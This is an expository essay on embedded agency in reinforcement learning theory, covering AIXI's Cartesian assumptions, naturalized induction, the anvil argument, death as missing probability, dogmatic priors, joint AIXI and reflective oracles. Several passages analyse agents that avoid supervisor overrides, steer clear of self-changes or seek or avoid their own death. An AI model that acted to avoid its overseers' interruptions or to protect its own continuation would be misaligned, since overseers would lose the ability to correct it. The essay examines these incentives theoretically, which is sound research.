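# Where an Agent's Treatment of Changes to Itself Comes From: the Prior or the Learning Rule

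## Agents that learn about a world they are part of

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers call the program the agent, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. In the usual mathematics, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards, and the two affect each other in no other way. But a real agent is a program running on a computer somewhere in the world, so events in the world can also damage it, override its actions or rewrite its code. An *embedded agent* is an agent that is a physical part of the world it learns about and acts on.

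A *self-change* is any event that alters which actions the agent's body carries out or how the agent will choose later. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives examples from engineering practice. A human overseer may interrupt a robot during training before it does something dangerous. A robot may damage its own actuators, the parts that move it, and lose the ability to perform some actions reliably. Engineers may introduce errors when they compress a trained controller to fit limited hardware. Whether an agent takes such events into account depends on its design, and the two obvious parts of the design to examine are the beliefs the agent starts with and the rule by which it learns.

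### Actions, rewards and values

The agent and its environment interact in a loop. The agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent updates its memory. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has seen so far. In the simplest setting, the observation reveals everything relevant to what happens next. Researchers then call the observation the *state* and the setting a *Markov decision process*. If the interaction stops and starts afresh, each run is an *episode*.

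What the agent tries to make large is the total of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines this *discounted return* from step t onwards as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

where rₜ is the reward for the action at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. The survey also offers a second reading of γ, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each next step. On that reading every discounting agent already allows for its own end. But it allows for it only as a fixed hazard, the same everywhere, which no action can raise or lower, and so discounting alone gives an agent no reason to stay away from the top of the stairs.

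The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Action values are more convenient for choosing actions, because an agent that has them can pick the action with the highest value, whereas an agent with only state values also needs to know where each action leads. The phrase "follows the policy afterwards" implies that the actions the policy selects are the actions that take place. This can be false for an embedded agent, and much of what follows depends on what a learner uses in place of this assumption.

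Agents get these numbers in different ways. A *model-based* learner learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, then uses those predictions to plan. A *model-free* learner estimates values or adjusts its policy directly from experience, without predicting the next observation. *On-policy* learning estimates the value of the policy that generates the data, while *off-policy* learning uses that data to estimate the value of a different policy, such as the best one available.

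A Bayesian learner keeps an explicit list of the ways the world might be, called its *hypothesis class*. Its *prior* is the set of weights it gives these hypotheses before any data arrive. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to "my arm always works" and "my arm works half the time". Three successful grasps move the weights to 8/9 and 1/9, and a single failure then moves them to 0 and 1. If the arm in fact seizes up in the rain, and that hypothesis is not on the list, no amount of experience in the rain will raise its weight above zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Theorists say that a prior has a *grain of truth* when the process generating the data is in the hypothesis class. For an embedded agent, that process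 includes whatever can happen to the agent.

### The Cartesian assumption

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), explain the difficulty with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head the entire game and every other game he might be playing, and he learns by ruling games out. He never has to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

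Emmy is part of the real world in which she acts. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. No screen or controller marks the boundary between her and the rest of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, and her parts can change, fail or work against each other. Her choice of action is also a fact about the world, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if that fact were different.

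Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Other writers call them Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The *Cartesian assumption* is that the agent stands outside its world and interacts with it only through the actions it sends and the percepts (observations and rewards) it receives. AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, is explicitly defined under this assumption. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small test worlds, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe the assumption as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning and false of any agent that runs on an actual computer.

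A Cartesian agent can still model many misfortunes. If Alexei's character loses a leg, Alexei will soon learn that the jump button no longer works. But he can't model an event that changes him rather than his character, so that he presses a different button from the one he decided on, decides differently from then on, or stops.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a case where being part of the environment matters even though nothing damages the agent. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent can crack the box open and take all ten, but finding out how requires an enormous computation, which generates heat. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Taking one prize gives a reward of 1, cracking the box gives 10, and overheating gives 0 whatever the agent does. The reward therefore depends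 on both the agent's action and what its processor was doing while it decided. A model of the environment whose only input is the action cannot represent this dependence.

### What naturalized induction asks for

Induction is using past observations to predict future ones. Its best-known idealization, Solomonoff induction, is Cartesian. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the learner's observations. A program n bits long gets prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, and the learner discards each program that contradicts the data. No computer can carry this out in full, but it is a very strong standard because the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable probability distribution is generating the observations.

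*Naturalized induction* is the problem of learning about the world with hypotheses that include the learner as a physical part of it. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger asks for a reasoner that treats itself, its incoming data and its conclusions as made of the same stuff as everything else it believes in. Such a reasoner would weigh "an anvil lands on my processor and there are no further observations" as an ordinary hypothesis alongside the others.

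Nobody has yet stated the problem exactly, let alone solved it, and Soares is helpful on why. Solomonoff's version comes with a full specification: which environments count as possible, how to score a predictor in each of them, and how much weight each one gets. For the naturalized version all of these are open. The possible environments ought to be the ones that contain the agent, but there is no agreed definition of what it is for a program to contain an agent. Scoring is unclear when the agent can build itself new sensors, or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict. And a preference for simple worlds needs some measure of simplicity over possible realities, where Solomonoff could count the bits in a program. (Bensinger divides the work differently and gets a longer list of subproblems.)

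Scaling the ideal learner down to something a computer could run does not help. Soares imagines a learner that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between observations. Working through all of these programs takes the learner more than t steps, so simulating a world that contains the learner does too. Such a world is therefore outside the hypothesis class, and the learner gives probability zero to its own existence.

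### Belief or learning rule

All of this places the problem in the agent's hypotheses, so the natural remedy is to add hypotheses in which the world can change the agent, give them sensible prior weights, and update by Bayes's rule. But many of the agents people build have no hypotheses about the world, Cartesian or otherwise. A model-free learner, for example, may consist of little more than a table of action values and a rule for adjusting them after each step. Yet it too will end up either taking actions that change it or avoiding them.

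In one of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built, the learning rule determined whether an agent avoided a change to itself. The agent has to reach a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking, it chooses nine tenths of its steps at random instead of following its policy, so it takes far longer to find the coin. The experimenters trained the same deep-learning agent with two update rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. Neither version was predicting what whisky does, so it is hard to maintain that beliefs about the world always decide how an agent treats such changes. This is only one toy world, though, and it does not establish that the update rule always decides this treatment.

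Does an agent's treatment of changes to itself depend on what it believes or on how it learns? If the right learning rule produces the right behaviour, does that solve part of naturalized induction, or does it only move the Cartesian assumption to where it is harder to see? These questions have become more pressing since *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduced an agent that is meant to be as general as AIXI but performs induction over action values instead of environments.

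### A shortcut and a detour

A very small example can distinguish the possible answers. The agent starts at a junction with two actions. *Shortcut* gives a reward of 2 and leads to room D, while *Detour* gives a reward of 0 and leads to room C. The agent can see which room it is in. In either room, it chooses between *Work*, which gives a reward of 10, and *Idle*, which gives 0, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

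The only difference between the rooms is that in C the agent always does what it chose, while in D it idles with probability 0.9, regardless of its choice. This is like a robot whose arm jams on the shortcut and afterwards responds to only one command in ten.

The *intended action* is the one the agent's policy selects, and the *executed action* is the one that takes place. An *override* is a self-change that replaces the intended action with the executed one. Langlois and Everitt, who use the terms "virtual" and "empirical" policy, formalize this by adding a function to the ordinary decision process. The function gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. In room C, it returns the policy unchanged. In room D, it cuts the policy's probability of Work to a tenth and assigns the remainder to Idle. Rewards depend on the executed action.

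Intending to Work is the best plan in both rooms, so the only real decision is at the junction. The expected reward from intending to Work is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 in D and 10 in C. An agent that does not account for the override will expect 10 in D as well.

| First action | Reward at once | Expected reward in the room | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, true figure | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 |
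| Detour, true figure | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Shortcut, blind to the override | 2 | 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |

The blind agent compares 11 with 9, takes the shortcut, and on average earns 6.1 points less per episode than the detour would give. Nine in ten trips through D return 2 and the tenth returns 11, for an average of 2.9, so the blind agent is treating the rare result as the normal one. A rough estimate of the danger is enough to choose correctly. If the override had probability p, Shortcut would be worth 2 + 9(1 − p), which is less than 9 when p is larger than 2/9, or about 22 percent. An agent that badly underestimates the true 90 percent will still take the detour, as long as its estimate is above that threshold.

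Every agent in the following sections faces this junction, and the key result is the number it calculates for Shortcut. Detour is the correct choice if the measure is reward, but it is not always the choice a designer would want. If the robot's arm jams in D, a robot that goes there regardless is defective. If a supervisor holds the robot back in D, the arithmetic is the same, but a robot that takes Detour to avoid its supervisor is a worse machine than one that enters D as though nobody were there.

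## How AIXI separates the agent from the world

AIXI is the best-known mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown world. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining Solomonoff induction with planning. The agent weighs every program that could be producing its percepts, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No machine can run AIXI, but theorists use it to find out which problems would remain if computing power were unlimited. One of those problems is that a real agent is part of the world it acts in.

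*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share two tapes, one on which the agent writes its actions and one on which the environment writes the agent's percepts. Each machine also has a private tape for its own calculations, which the other can neither read nor alter. The environment can therefore affect the agent only by sending it percepts, and cannot change its memory or program.

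### Environments, weights and planning

In AIXI's definition, an *environment* is a function from actions to probabilities of percepts. Theorists write it as

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

which stands for the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. Each percept e includes a reward r. The double bar separates what the function predicts, on the left, from what it takes as given, on the right. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

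The hypothesis class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, by producing better and better underestimates. That covers everything a computer could simulate. AIXI does not know which of these environments it is in, so it predicts with a weighted average of them all:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over all environments in the class. The prior weight w(ν) is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes's rule.

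To choose an action at step t, AIXI looks ahead to a final step m and evaluates

max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [(rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)]

It then takes the action aₜ that attains the outermost maximum. The expression is easiest to follow from the right. For every course that events could have taken up to the last step, AIXI finds the last action with the highest expected reward. It then goes back one step and averages over the percepts that could have come just before, and so on to the present. Percepts get an average because the agent doesn't control them, and actions get a maximum because, supposedly, it does. (With discounting, each reward is first multiplied by its discount factor.)

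### Three assumptions in one definition

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. This dualism combines three assumptions, though writers tend to discuss it as one. A designer could drop any one of the three and keep the other two.

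One assumption is that actions are inputs to the hypotheses and get no probability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, warn that the notation is misleading because an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. So Bayes's rule doesn't change any hypothesis's weight when an unexpected action appears in the record. If the formula selected Work and the record shows Idle, every hypothesis takes Idle as an input and predicts the next percept. This assumption belongs to the hypothesis class, since it concerns what sort of object a hypothesis is.

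Another is that no hypothesis contains the agent. The reason comes from the theory of what programs can compute. A program computes something in the ordinary sense if it stops with the right answer. Something is *limit computable*, which is a weaker condition, if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Anything harder requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a given program will ever stop.

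*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI in its original form is not even limit computable. One reason is that it is very hard to determine that two actions have exactly the same value, even though it then doesn't matter which one the agent takes. The other reason is how the original formula handles survival. An agent that accepts nearly optimal actions and uses a revised formula is limit computable, but in general still not computable.

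An environment that contained AIXI would have to compute AIXI's choices, and no program can do that. The class includes worlds with robots, cameras and processors, and some with machines that behave much like AIXI for a while, but none that contain AIXI itself. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and t steps per cycle. It can't consider a world that contains itself either because, as Soares pointed out, it needs about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle, more than any of those programs is allowed.

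This assumption also belongs to the class, but it concerns which worlds the class covers. It is often harmless, because when actions are inputs, a hypothesis doesn't need to account for where they come from, and a world can be perfectly predictable given the actions. The assumption matters when the agent's computing affects its percepts other than through its actions, as with the thermometer in Soares's prize box, or when a hypothesis has to predict the actions themselves.

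Finally, AIXI assumes that its future choices will be the best ones and that they will be carried out. This assumption is built into the planning formula, which takes a maximum at every later step. Fox points out in *Anvil Problem* that the definition keeps this assumption even when something will predictably destroy or change the agent's hardware. AIXI doesn't assign a probability to the assumption, so it isn't a belief that evidence could weaken.

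Correcting the hypotheses would not change the formula. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes "ignorant" value functions, which predict the future as an agent unaware of self-modification would, from "realistic" ones, which allow for changes to the agent's policy. The paper notes that an agent whose world-model includes self-modification could still optimize an ignorant value function, in which case it would plan as if it were not going to change, even though it knew it was.

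None of these assumptions belongs to the prior weights. A prior can only divide belief among the hypotheses already in the class, so no choice of weights will give actions a probability, add a world that contains the agent, or alter what the formula does at later steps. (There are variants of AIXI that give actions probabilities or enlarge the class until the agent fits inside it, but those change the definition.)

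### AIXI at the junction

Suppose AIXI has been through the junction many times and its record holds the executed actions. The record for room D shows about nine Idles for every Work. AIXI's beliefs about the rewards and the rooms are now correct, and every hypothesis that still has noticeable weight predicts every percept correctly.

When AIXI now plans, its formula takes the maximum of 10 for Work and 0 for Idle in D, which is 10. It does the same in C. AIXI therefore values Shortcut at 11 and Detour at 9, as would an agent that did not account for the override. It takes Shortcut and receives an average discounted return of 2.9.

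Further experience does not correct AIXI's error of 8.1 in the value of Shortcut, because the agent is not wrong about any percept. In a thousand trips through D, around 900 end in Idle, and each time the leading hypotheses correctly predict a reward of 0. The only trace of the override is the long run of Idles, which the hypotheses take as given. If the record held intended actions instead, AIXI could learn, as an ordinary fact about the environment, that Work in D yields a reward of 10 only one time in ten.

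In the same example, a repair would have to change both the hypothesis class and the formula. If the hypotheses had an extra part that correctly predicted that the executed action in D will be Idle with probability 0.9, the formula would still take the maximum in D, so Shortcut would still come out at 11. To get 2.9, the formula would have to average over the actions that will actually be executed, but AIXI's hypotheses don't supply the probabilities this requires. AIXI's incomputability, which gets much of the attention, plays no part here, since a person could simulate this world by hand with a coin.

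### The anvil argument

The most famous objection to AIXI concerns destruction. Fox quotes a 2008 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". Bensinger later turned the remark into a general case against agents built on Solomonoff induction. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A real AIXI would run on hardware, and a falling anvil would destroy it.
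2. AIXI's hypotheses supply percepts for as long as the agent supplies actions, so none of them describes the end of its experience.
3. Adding hypotheses in which percepts stop would not help much. An instruction to stop makes a program longer, which lowers its weight, and the agent has no experience of stopping that could raise it again.
4. AIXI's estimate of what follows the anvil therefore comes almost entirely from hypotheses in which it goes on perceiving and acting.
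5. Going by those hypotheses, dropping the anvil will at some point look better than leaving it alone.
6. So at some point AIXI drops the anvil.

The first premise is true of any physical machine, and Bensinger's diagnosis centres on the second. AIXI connects every hypothesis to experience by one fixed rule, that the agent senses whatever the program prints. Even if the program simulates in detail a processor and the anvil that flattens it, it must still print something afterwards for the agent to sense. People regard both having their brain crushed and seeing an anvil as events in the physical world, but for AIXI the crushing is an event inside the program and the seeing is a symbol on the output tape. Bensinger calls the result immortalism, and argues that even if AIXI knew all the physics of its own hardware, it would still draw the wrong conclusion about its mind.

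The second premise is false of AIXI's official definition, though, because the class of environments already includes ones that stop producing percepts. Bensinger anticipates something like this objection and includes the third premise to address it, which makes the argument depend on how the environments are weighted.

How small the weight must be depends on how much AIXI would gain by dropping the anvil. Suppose a hypothesis needs 10 extra bits to specify stopping after the anvil falls, so that the odds against stopping are 1,024 to 1. Let V be the total reward AIXI expects if it leaves the anvil alone, and let V + g be the total the other hypotheses predict if it drops the anvil. If death brings no further reward, AIXI drops the anvil only when g is larger than V/1,024. So if V is positive and there is nothing to gain, even a tiny probability of death is enough to make AIXI leave the anvil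 alone.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, which is the weakest of the six. "Just to see what happens" suggests curiosity, but AIXI explores only when the expected reward justifies it. Leike and Hutter even complain that agents of this type explore too little. So "will drop the anvil" should be "may drop the anvil, if its remaining hypotheses predict more reward for doing so". This is still a serious defect in something proposed as an ideal. Fox's page also records the reply that carefully redefining AIXI's behaviour off its own policy may patch the problem in practice.

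### Death as missing probability

AIXI's class of environments includes programs that print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude these programs because the halting problem rules out any general method for identifying them. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. A function of this kind is called a *semimeasure*.

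Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that when the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible next percepts sum to less than 1, the shortfall is its estimate of its chance of dying. If they sum to 0.7, the agent assigns probability 0.3 to receiving no percept. AIXI acts only after receiving a percept, so if none comes it never acts again.

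They prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. This is because a future that doesn't exist and a future in which every reward is 0 both add nothing to the sum of expected rewards. AIXI therefore behaves as though the reward for being dead were 0, although its definition sets no such reward.

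*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example of this. At each step the agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but choosing 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing 1 has a value of 1, while always choosing 2 would have a value of 2 if it were safe, but the risk reduces this to 2/3. An agent with correct beliefs about this environment therefore gives up the larger reward to stay alive, and it needs no hypothesis about hardware to do so.

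Martin and colleagues show that, because death has an implicit value of 0, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. Suppose an agent can earn 0.6 at every step for ever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent takes the first fatal action it can find. With ordinary probabilities, which sum to 1, this subtraction would not change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers might use the effect as a tripwire, because an agent built to seek its own death would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

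The planning formula also affects how the agent treats death. Hutter's original version counts rewards only along histories that reach the horizon, then takes the horizon to infinity. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, an agent that always chooses 2 survives forever with probability zero. With the same hypotheses and weights, the original formula values that policy at 0 and the revised one values it at 2/3, because the original leaves out rewards the agent collects before dying.

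This assumes that the agent knows the risks, but AIXI has to learn them, and it learns them badly. Every risky environment has a safe twin, which scales up the percept probabilities proportionally so that they sum to 1. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and AIXI starts with equal weight on that environment and its twin. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 0.9. After 50 steps the odds are about 1 to 194, so AIXI is nearly certain that it is safe, even though the risk of death at the next step is still 10 percent.

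Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, whatever the real chance is. The true environment can only lose weight relative to its safe twin, the same environment without the risk of death, because the only event that could count as evidence for the danger is the agent's death, and the agent does no updating after that.

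Avoiding a danger, however, gives AIXI no evidence about whether it is real. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can either stay put safely or jump off a cliff to certain death. If the agent never jumps, this environment predicts the same percepts as an otherwise identical one where jumping is safe. AIXI's relative belief in the two therefore stays the same, and it continues to think the cliff may be deadly.

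Contrary to the second premise, AIXI's class includes hypotheses in which dropping the anvil kills it. But AIXI can never learn from a fatal accident, and each time it survives a drop, those hypotheses become less probable. If AIXI has never tried dropping an anvil, its estimate of the danger, relative to the safe alternative, stays about where the prior set it.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability means death. A hypothesis may stop producing predictions because it is a defective predictor, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They propose treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next, so that it could be spread over the possible continuations in any way. The Choquet integral, an established way of averaging under such ignorance, reproduces AIXI's usual value function. An agent that maximizes rewards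 in the standard way can therefore act the same under either interpretation, and the choice between them matters in practice only when the agent has some other utility function. Leike and Hutter had already called semimeasures mainly a technical trick whose interpretation makes no difference.

Either way, a shortfall can only represent an agent that stops, not one that carries on differently. In room D the percepts keep coming and their probabilities sum to 1, so there is no shortfall. Even an AIXI that predicted its own death perfectly would still value Shortcut at 11.

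### What the weights can do by themselves

The prior's weights cannot remove any of the three assumptions, but they can determine what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter prove this using what they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they build an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever from the first time it deviates. They call this outcome hell. The new prior puts weight 1/2 on this environment and ε/2 on ξ, for a small ε. Every environment in the class keeps some positive weight, so the prior is still universal.

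Let rewards be scaled so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1, and let ε be 0.01. As long as the agent has kept to the policy, its rescaled weights are about 0.99 on the environment with hell in it and 0.0099 on the ordinary mixture. Deviating has value 0 in the first and at most 1 in the second, so its overall value is at most about 0.0099. Keeping to the policy has the same value as it does under ξ. If that value is more than 0.01, the policy's next action is the only optimal one.

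AIXI never learns that hell isn't there. The two parts of the prior predict exactly the same percepts along the prescribed path, so their relative weights never change. The agent will leave the path only if it expects almost no reward from staying on it.

One corollary is that, if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for life. Others concern the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward over all the environments in the class, weighted by a universal prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different prior, and with a suitable prior in the measure, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that don't contain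 the mixture, by pairing each environment with a copy that has hell attached and moving most of the weight to the copies.

These priors are contrived, and nobody would choose one in quite this form by accident, but the theorem matters because nobody has a principled way to exclude them. When Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence, a poor choice of universal prior adds only a limited number of errors, because the learner's beliefs don't affect the data it receives. But an agent's data depend on its actions, so a prior that keeps it from taking a course of action also keeps it from getting the evidence about that course.

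At the junction, a weight much lower than 99 percent is enough to keep AIXI from ever trying Shortcut. Suppose AIXI gives weight q to the hypothesis that taking Shortcut makes every reward 0 for ever, including the 2 it would normally receive at once. Shortcut is then worth 11 × (1 − q), which is less than Detour's 9 when q is more than 2/11, or about 18 percent. If q is 30 percent, Shortcut is worth 7.7, so AIXI takes Detour every time and never tests the hypothesis. To an observer, the agent would seem to be sensibly avoiding the room where its arm jams. But if the fault were in C instead of D, the same agent would still take Detour, for an average return of 0.9, when Shortcut would bring it 11.

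## Extending the prior to the agent's own actions

AIXI overvalues Shortcut because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions and its planning formula assumes that the best later action will always take place. The obvious first repair is to have the hypotheses predict the agent's actions along with its percepts. The agent can then learn from its record that Work rarely happens in room D. Several researchers have defined such agents, which differ mainly in how they use the predictions.

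### One mixture for actions and percepts

The most direct version is *joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter define by applying ordinary Solomonoff induction to the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if the actions were simply more data. Each hypothesis ν generates both actions and percepts, and the mixture is

ξ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ)

There is no double bar this time because the hypotheses take nothing as given.

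To plan, the agent still has to know which percepts follow which actions. It works out how probable each percept eₜ is, given the history so far and the action aₜ. The result is an average of the hypotheses' predictions, in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to

w(ν) × ν(a₁e₁…eₜ₋₁aₜ)

AIXI weights its hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. Joint AIXI also counts how well they predict actions, including the action the agent is considering. It then plans as AIXI does, taking a maximum at every later step.

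An agent that reasons like this treats its own action as evidence about the world, which philosophers call *evidential decision theory*. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to "my arm is free", which makes Work certain, and "my arm has jammed", which gives Work a one in ten chance. Given that it Works, the weight on the free arm rises from 1/2 to 10/11. If a jam also brings a repair bill of 11, the robot expects to pay 5.5 overall, but only 1 given that it Works. That estimate is accurate, since an arm that has just worked is probably not jammed. The reasoning goes wrong when the planner treats Work as something it can simply choose.

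At the junction, Joint AIXI has learned from its record to predict Idle in D with a probability close to 0.9. But its formula, like AIXI's, takes the maximum in D, so it still values Shortcut at 11. The prediction could change this value only by shifting weight between hypotheses, and executing Work yields 10 under every hypothesis with noticeable weight.

Wyeth and Hutter call the rule "somewhat short-sighted" for a different reason: it does not condition its predictions on the actions the agent intends to take later. Conditioning on those actions would not help in D, where the agent intends to Work.

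### What joint AIXI can fail to learn

Predicting actions also makes learning harder. Wyeth and Hutter show this with an environment where each percept copies the previous action, so choosing 1 gives a reward of 1 and choosing 0 gives a reward of 0. AIXI learns this easily because its copying hypothesis takes the actions as given and predicts every percept correctly, so AIXI's mixture always gives the true percepts at least some fixed probability.

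In the joint mixture, a hypothesis must assign probabilities to actions as well as percepts. One that models the actions as fair coin tosses and the percepts as copies of the actions predicts every percept correctly. But because it gives each action a probability of 1/2, after 20 steps it has assigned the history a probability of only 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A hypothesis that predicts percepts less well but actions better can end up with more posterior weight.

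Wyeth and Hutter prove that the damage can last forever. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the true percepts goes to zero. They adapt an earlier theorem that Solomonoff induction can fail to predict every second bit of a sequence even when that bit always repeats the one before it. No program can generate such a sequence, so the theorem in effect lets an adversary choose the agent's actions. This is partly justified because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Its real actions therefore also come from outside the hypothesis class, and the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners don't cover them.

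*Solomonoff normalization*, a small change to the mixture, removes part of the problem. The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol, like AIXI's, can sum to less than 1, so normalization divides each of them by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the normalized mixture's probability for the correct next percept goes to 1, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

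If the record holds executed actions, the junction is deterministic, because Work always yields 10 and Idle always yields 0. So this theorem guarantees that normalized joint AIXI will come to predict every percept in D correctly, but it will still value Shortcut at 11.

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the harmful sequences itself, or whether it learns to behave well in ordinary environments. AIXI is guaranteed to learn quickly in every environment in its class when it follows its own policy, and Wyeth and Hutter would like the same guarantee for joint AIXI. They conclude that these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to keep actions out of the predictions. They also briefly define a variant that scores each hypothesis only on how well it predicts percepts. The variant's mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's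 mixture does, so the variant would learn the copying environment.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Adding joint AIXI's policy to its own hypothesis class doesn't obviously help, because the policy depends on the class. Enlarging the class changes the best policy, and the new policy may lie outside the enlarged class. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993 for players who hold beliefs about one another's strategies.

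Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some step t, or until betrayed, and then always defect. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so this class of strategies contains its own best replies. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. Before their paper, theorists knew only small classes that contained their own best replies.

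Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. The question is whether T, run on x with access to this same oracle, prints 1 with probability greater than p. If so, the oracle must answer yes. If T prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle must answer no. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose at random.

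The oracle has to be able to answer at random because a program can ask about itself. For example, a program can ask whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows any answer at that value.

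With such an oracle, an agent's best policy can be one of its own hypotheses. Suppose the agent has two actions, and that we scale values to lie between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues write a program that prints 1 with probability

(value of the first action − value of the second action + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2, and takes the first action if the answer is yes. When the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, since either action will do. The agent therefore never has to detect ties, which are part of what makes AIXI so hard to compute. The policy is a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of such programs. Leike and colleagues prove that this works for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, and that the class also contains every computable policy.

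They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A search program lists all possible questions and answers them in stages. At stage k it has provisional answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and checks them by running the relevant programs for k steps. If no consistent set of answers extends the current one, it backtracks. Each stage offers only finitely many choices, so every answer eventually settles. The oracle can randomize, which hides enough information that no program can use it to solve the halting problem.

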